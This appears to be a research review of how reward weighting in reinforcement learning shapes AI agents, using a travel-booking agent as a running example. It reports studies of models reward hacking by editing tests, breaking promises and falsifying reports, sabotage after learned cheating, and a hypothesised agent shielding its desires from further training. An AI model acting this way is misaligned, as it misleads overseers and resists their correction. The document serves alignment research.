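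Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a more formal account of how traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separately measures each training pressure that makes a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues report testing it across different training pipelines and models. Even if varied training favours reward-seeking, that is no reason to expect the same from slowly raising one reward, because raising the travel agent's task reward on the same 8,000 trips would vary the agent's rewards but not its tasks.

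### Shaping desires too little or too much

Byrnes warns that if training shapes an agent's desires too closely to its reward function, the agent will also come to want whatever the reward function gets wrong. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of a health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and which might force the user to exercise endlessly. Byrnes also warns that if training shapes the desires too little, the agent may settle on early, crude versions of what its designers wanted and then protect them from further training.

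An agent could protect its desires from training by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes compares this to people who never try cocaine because they foresee that it would change what they want. An agent might at first meet only cases in which finishing the task and earning the reward coincide, and might come to want the task finished. If it were capable enough, it could then avoid cases in which one happens without the other, so that its training never rewarded it for anything else.

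Critics object that this requires task and reward to match almost perfectly early on. If small mismatches are everywhere, as with the grader that rejects one genuine booking in 100, the agent learns from them before it can foresee anything.

The agent would also have to know how its training works, because the same desire leads to opposite behaviour under different learning algorithms. For example, an agent might want raspberries but get its reward for blueberries. If each reward strengthens the particular desire that led to it, the agent should avoid blueberries so that it doesn't start wanting them. If training instead selects whole policies by their total reward, the agent should collect blueberries, because training will keep a high-scoring policy, including its desire for raspberries.

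### Could a slow rise get past foresight?

A gradual increase might defeat an agent's foresight by making every change too small to worry about. This is a conjecture, and none of the experiments described here tests it. The simple learner from the previous section can at least show what it would take. Its booking rate starts at 20% and, without normalisation, changes as follows over stages of 1,000 hard trips:

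| Booking rate after stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | 16% | 16% | 20% | 35% | 69% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Jump after stage 4 | 16% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 35% | 86% | 94% | 96% |

Suppose the agent predicts before each stage how much its booking rate will rise, and stops booking on hard trips altogether if the predicted rise is more than 10 percentage points. The larger reward then has no bookings to strengthen. This agent would refuse the gradual schedule at stage 4 and the jump at stage 5. In the gradual schedule, the reward rises by the same amount at each stage, but the behaviour changes mostly in the middle, where the change is easy to notice.

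An agent that looked only 100 trips ahead would find smaller rises in its booking rate, at most about 4 points on the gradual schedule and about 8 after the jump. It would accept both if its limit were 10 points, but with a limit of 5 it would refuse the jump and accept the gradual schedule, as the conjecture requires. But the agent could avoid this problem by comparing its predicted behaviour with its behaviour at the start of training instead of its current behaviour. The gradual schedule would also give it more time to notice the change.

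People often know that cocaine is addictive because others have told them. An agent in training gets no such warning about a particular reward, and most agents can't choose their own training tasks. An agent with too little foresight to recognise the danger wouldn't resist the reward, so a gradual schedule would have no resistance to overcome.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

Højmark and colleagues devised a version of the test in which the experimenter changes what earns the reward. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents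 reverse these preferences. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of their respective graders' preferences, the more reward-seeking the original model was.

In early experiments, the documents described only one authority's preference, and models sometimes inferred that the others shared it. A model that wanted to please users might then follow the grader's preference because it believed users shared it. Describing a second authority with a conflicting preference rules this out. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of a plain statement in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test.

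They checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the authority each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks, perhaps because the original model already did.

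They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The first tests used matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader over every other authority more often, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any document.

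Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. In each pair of copies, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
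|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise far less often than the checkpoint had before reading any documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. That effect makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the gap between the copies grew.

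Training that rewarded cheating also made models favour the grader more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

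In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method needs adjusting. Their evidence of a rise comes from one run of one model family.

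### Score-seeking against a fixed goal

The o3 comparison doesn't vary the size of the reward. A late checkpoint has trained for longer than an early one and collected more reward in total. Either difference could explain the rise in reward-seeking, as could a growing ability to work out what a grader rewards. To test the effect of magnitude, researchers would have to train models on the same tasks with rewards of different sizes, then apply the contrastive documents to each model.

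The results also give some reason to doubt the fourth premise, that an agent which puts one goal first in training will keep doing so after that goal stops earning more reward. When the late checkpoint learned that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. Finishing the task had dominated its behaviour, but much of that dominance depended on what it expected to score well. A travel agent like this one would stop overspending once it learned that bookings over the limit no longer earned reward.

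That makes it easier to correct than an agent with a fixed desire for bookings, but only while it believes a grader is watching and it knows what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether such a model values the score for its own sake or to protect some other goal, since it would respond to the documents in the same way in either case. So there is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on the grader, but the claims that a larger reward creates a lasting goal, and that raising the reward slowly creates a stronger one, still rest on argument.

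## What the evidence suggests for training schedules

On this evidence, designers have more reason to limit how large one reward becomes relative to the others than to worry about how slowly it rises. They also have reason to watch for easy rewards, which can dominate at any size. Researchers have proposed several ways to address these problems but have seldom tested them on goals that truly conflict.

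### Weights that follow performance

Designers can adjust a reward's weight based on the agent's performance instead of on a fixed schedule. This adaptive weighting lowers the weight of rewards the agent already earns almost every time and raises the weight of those it rarely earns. Three methods from 2026 do this for language models.

The simplest weighting scheme, from *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), makes each reward's weight proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, this ratio is 2 if the model earns the reward 20% of the time and 0.33 if it earns it 90% of the time.

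Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combine three signals in a method called AMRP. With the settings from their mathematics experiments, the weight of reward *i* is proportional to

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\;\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\;\ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

Here μᵢ is the reward's running average, μ̄ is the mean of these averages across all rewards, σᵢ is the reward's spread and Δᵢ is the latest change in its average. The first factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it varies a lot, and the third when its average is falling.

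*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics, lists of criteria on which a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers estimate how nearly the first model satisfies each criterion, as a fraction *P* that depends mostly on its better answers, and multiply the criterion's weight by roughly (1 − *P*)². They then rescale the weights to keep the total constant.

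AMRP made the largest difference in mathematics, where Yuan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with rewards for accuracy, format and staying within a length limit. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Double weight on accuracy throughout | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
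| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. AMRP made it more accurate than before training, but its format score was about 24 points lower than with equal weights. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about format. The results come from single runs.

The other two methods brought smaller gains. SAW improved accuracy on a tool-use benchmark by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Focal Reward raised average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best constant weights. For a seven-billion-parameter model on general tasks, the pass rate on the hardest criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the rate on easy criteria barely changed. The gain depended on continuing to update the weights. When Huang and colleagues calculated the new weights once and froze them, the model averaged 46.0, about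 the same as with equal weights and below the 48.6 it reached with full Focal Reward.

With adaptive weights, designers also don't have to guess which goal the model will learn first. Qian and colleagues designed their tool-use schedules expecting the model to learn format before correctness. On the same task, He and colleagues found that correctness levelled off within about 30 steps, while most of the progress on format came later.

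### Whether adaptive weights create an escalation

Raising the weight of a lagging reward is itself an escalation, and it can be a steep one. Suppose the travel agent finishes 20% of its bookings and keeps to the spending limit 90% of the time, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each. If neither rate is changing and *P* equals the success rate, the three rules give these weights, scaled to add up to 2:

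| Method | Weight on bookings | Weight on the limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAW | 1.71 | 0.29 | 6 |
| AMRP | 1.93 | 0.07 | 27 |
| Focal Reward | 1.97 | 0.03 | 64 |

On a hard trip, all three rules would now favour overspending. Unlike a timetable, they would reverse the change if the agent often broke the limit, because the limit would then be the lagging goal. But they push towards equal success on both goals, whatever the designer's priorities. If bookings lag because the limit makes some of them impossible, the rules weaken the limit because the agent meets it more often than it completes bookings.

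A rule that an agent almost always keeps is especially likely to get too little weight. If the travel agent kept to the limit on 99% of trips and finished half its bookings, SAW would give bookings ten times the weight of the limit. Designers can counteract this by adding a fixed priority weight, which both SAW and AMRP allow, or by leaving important rules out of the adaptive scheme. It is unclear how well these precautions would work, because Yuan and colleagues leave strongly conflicting rewards and safety training to future work, and He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

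### Capped and diminishing rewards

Constant weights don't protect a rule either if the task can become valuable enough. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an agent that adds up its objectives with fixed weights. As the value of completing the task grows, the agent's probability of choosing it over a rule of conduct approaches one, even in situations where people never reward that choice. Capping the task's value can prevent this. If the travel agent's reward for a booking could never exceed 1.5, stopping on a hard trip would always earn it more reward.

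A diminishing reward has no cap, but each additional hour of a task adds less than the one before. Suppose the agent divides a ten-hour day between making bookings and filing receipts, and bookings have a weight of 8. A linear reward gives 8 for each hour of bookings and 1 for each hour of receipts. A diminishing reward could give 8 ln(*h*) + ln(10 − *h*), where *h* is the number of hours spent on bookings. The table shows what the agent gains and loses by moving one more hour to bookings.

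| Hours of bookings | Linear: gain | Linear: loss | Diminishing: gain | Diminishing: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 6 | 8 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.22 |
| From 7 to 8 | 8 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| From 8 to 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| From 9 to 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.84 | Unlimited |

With the linear reward, the agent does best by abandoning receipts, as it would at any weight above 1. With the diminishing reward, it does best by spending 8.9 hours on bookings and 1.1 on receipts. At weights of 1, 2 and 4, it would spend 5, 6.7 and 8 hours on bookings. Strict matching predicts these same shares, so a rising weight would shift the agent's time gradually and never eliminate the smaller goal.

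The drawback of the diminishing reward is a weaker incentive for difficult work. Suppose the agent could spend its ninth hour of bookings on a complicated group trip with a 30% chance of success. Under the linear reward, the attempt earns 2.4 on average and forgoes 1 in receipts, so it is worthwhile. Under the diminishing reward, it earns 0.28 on average and forgoes 0.69, so the agent would do better to leave the group without tickets. A designer could increase the reward for difficult trips, but would then have to judge their difficulty in advance.

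A cap also doesn't prevent an agent from learning a shortcut. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agents earned a homeostatic reward for relieving three simulated needs, such as the need to see something new. They lost reward when the needs grew back, so they could earn at most 0.75 from relief in any attempt. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero.

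Using the reset action instead of doing the task was a poor strategy. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and still reaching the goal. Yet even with a cap on what the shortcut could earn, only 2 of 80 agents learned the task when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. Most of the agents with the reset action ended up behaving almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 per reset solved the problem in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 only 3 of 20 agents learned the task.

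### Practising other goals during task training

Developers can also keep training an agent on its other goals while they train it on the task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested this with models that worked under restrictions on their actions. Before training, the model finished the task without breaking a restriction in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone cut this to 25.0%, while subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward raised it to 91.7%. The model trained with the penalty still used extra resources when it had permission, so it had not simply become more cautious. However, these tasks always had a permitted solution, unlike the travel agent's hard trips.

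Alignment training may not carry over to situations it doesn't cover. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in Anthropic's real coding environments, where it learned to cheat. The model also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well on chat-style tests, but such tests poorly predict how a model will behave as a coding agent.

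Safety training that comes before task training can help by making bad behaviour rare, because reinforcement learning strengthens only what a model already does. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared models with and without earlier safety training and attributes this protection to the training rather than to model size. But safety training reduced harmful behaviour in some environments and increased it in others, depending on their design.

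This protection can also wear off. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a model can do a task honestly, which succeeds 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the full reward. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns to be honest first, but with enough training it eventually cheats. Applying this gap in reward to the simple learner described earlier, with a step size of 0.1, shows how long the delay might be:

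| Cheating at the start | Updates until the agent cheats half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 330 |
| 1% | 2,700 |
| 0.1% | 25,000 |

Making cheating ten times rarer delays it by a factor of eight or nine. Multiplying the rewards by eight without normalising them would cut the delay to an eighth in each case, so escalating rewards could bring on cheating sooner.

Brennan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an agent that counts how often each choice has earned a reward and chooses in the same proportions. Suppose it starts with a count of one for the task and one for the rule, then has 98 experiences in which only keeping the rule earns a reward. After this training, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. Ten task-only experiences, in which only the task earns a reward, raise this to 10%, and 98 raise it to 50%. With ten times as much training on the rule, reaching 50% would take about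 ten times as many task-only experiences. But if the agent remembered only its last 100 experiences, 50 task-only experiences would be enough, however long the earlier training had lasted.

A small amount of mixed training would not protect the rule in this model. If one experience in ten still rewarded the rule and the rest rewarded the task, the agent would eventually break the rule 90% of the time. Agents that maximise reward don't match frequencies this way, but the example suggests that developers should check how much practice a goal needs, especially in situations where the task competes with it.

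Mixing in many kinds of graded alignment tasks also makes training more varied, which could favour reward-seeking if the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* is right. A reward-seeking model would pass the alignment tasks too.

### Giving reward-seeking a harmless outlet

Redwood Research has proposed accepting that flawed training may produce some reward-seeking and making it as harmless as possible. Anders, in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, calls this a spillway, after the channel that releases excess water from a dam. The proposal has three stages:

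1. Before reinforcement learning, developers teach the model to want a high score on its current task, up to a fixed maximum of 1, and to believe what they tell it about scoring.
2. During training, the model will sometimes cheat to score well. The hope is that the reward then strengthens this limited wish and not a more dangerous motive, such as a desire for long-term power.
3. In deployment, developers promise the model a score of 1 whatever it does, perhaps on condition that it doesn't behave dangerously. Cheating no longer gains it anything, so its other motives can guide its behaviour.

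The last stage deliberately adds satiation to a system that would otherwise lack it. This stage also depends on the maximum reward staying fixed. If designers raised a task reward from 1 to 8 during training, the model might learn to seek scores above 1, and a promise of 1 might no longer satiate it.

The proposal works only if the model still has good motives once its wish for a score is satisfied. Anders worries that the wish could displace them, because it alone is enough to earn the highest reward. Alignment training might then fail to restore them, since the model would behave well in order to score well. Anders hopes that good motives will survive if developers instil them deeply beforehand, link them to the wish for a score, or keep reinforcing them with examples of good behaviour.

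Satisfying the wish also has risks. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* warns that a satisfied model might "try less hard", and suggests keeping a small bonus for good work. It also warns that a model with a hidden ambition for power might pursue it more single-mindedly once its easily satisfied wishes are met. The promise also doesn't stop cheating that has become a reflex, because such cheating doesn't depend on wanting a score.

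*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test. The researchers first trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about an invented AI with a spillway motivation and on 200 examples of such an AI cheating because it wanted a score. They then trained it on programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a correct program failed, but the model could pass by copying the expected answers into its code. During training, they told the model that its wish for a score was unsatisfied. In the final test, they told it that the wish was satisfied.

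They compared this with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to cheat during training so that it won't learn to cheat without being told to.

| Method | Cheating in the final test |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with documents and examples | About 10% |
| Spillway, with documents only | About 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Instruction to use this particular cheat | About 0% |

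The spillway result is promising, but the model had preparation that the models trained with inoculation prompts did not. The 200 examples used the same cheat as the later training, and even before reinforcement learning the model cheated about 40% of the time when told that it was unsatisfied and almost never when told that it was satisfied.

The promise of a high score may not explain the result either. Commenters on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* pointed out that the model might have learned to cheat only in response to the training prompt, regardless of its content. Similarly, two small models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated almost every time when the prompt described a loophole and almost never when it didn't. One commenter suggested changing only a few words between the training and test prompts, so that the model would have to respond to the meaning of those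 words.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the wish for a score displaces better motives. Every training problem was flawed, so the model had no useful skills to learn and no honest way to earn the reward. On simple problems with correct tests, the unsatisfied model still cheated, although an honest program would have earned the same score.

### What to record while a weight rises

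Whichever schedule designers choose, the total reward is a poor guide to its effects. In Yuan and colleagues' run with equal weights, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Engineers can catch such changes by recording several measures each time they raise a weight:

| Measure | What a change could reveal |
|---|---|
| Average and spread of each reward, before weighting | One goal getting worse while the total improves |
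| Share of groups in which every answer earns the same amount of a given reward | A reward that no longer contributes to training |
| Entropy, number of methods in use and pass@*k* | Narrowing |
| Choices on a fixed set of hard trips | Growing dominance of one goal |
| Spending on trips where a cheap ticket exists | Carelessness that the rewards don't favour |
| Choices in a new job without scoring | A preference that extends beyond the training task |

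The last three are tests with learning switched off. Engineers should keep these test trips out of training and vary the penalty for overspending on some of them to measure how much the agent will sacrifice. They also need a second agent whose reward weight stays constant, because longer training alone can change behaviour.

Engineers may be able to predict some problems before they raise the weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasting how common a behaviour will become from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on starting frequency alone, and they correctly predicted that a change to the reward would suppress misbehaviour. Engineers could make the same forecast for each planned weight. If the travel agent overspends on 1% of trips, for example,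 they can calculate the weight at which overspending would begin to earn more reward than the alternatives. During training, they can use the equation that Soubki and colleagues tested to check whether an unrewarded trait is spreading because it is correlated with reward.

The most informative test comes after designers lower the weight again and give the agent enough time to adjust. After the gradual rise described earlier, the simple learner books on 96% of hard trips. If the task reward then returns to 1 and the rewards aren't normalised, the learner still books on 93% of hard trips after another 8,000 of them, and it takes 20,000 to return to its original 20%. With GRPO's normalisation, it returns to 20% after about 5,000 hard trips.

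This agent has no lasting goal and its policy changes slowly, so a slow recovery is weak evidence that the gradual rise in reward created one. A better test would compare two agents that are booking equally often at the moment the reward drops, one trained with a gradual rise and the other with a sudden jump. If the agent trained with the gradual rise consistently took longer to recover, the gradual rise would be a plausible cause.
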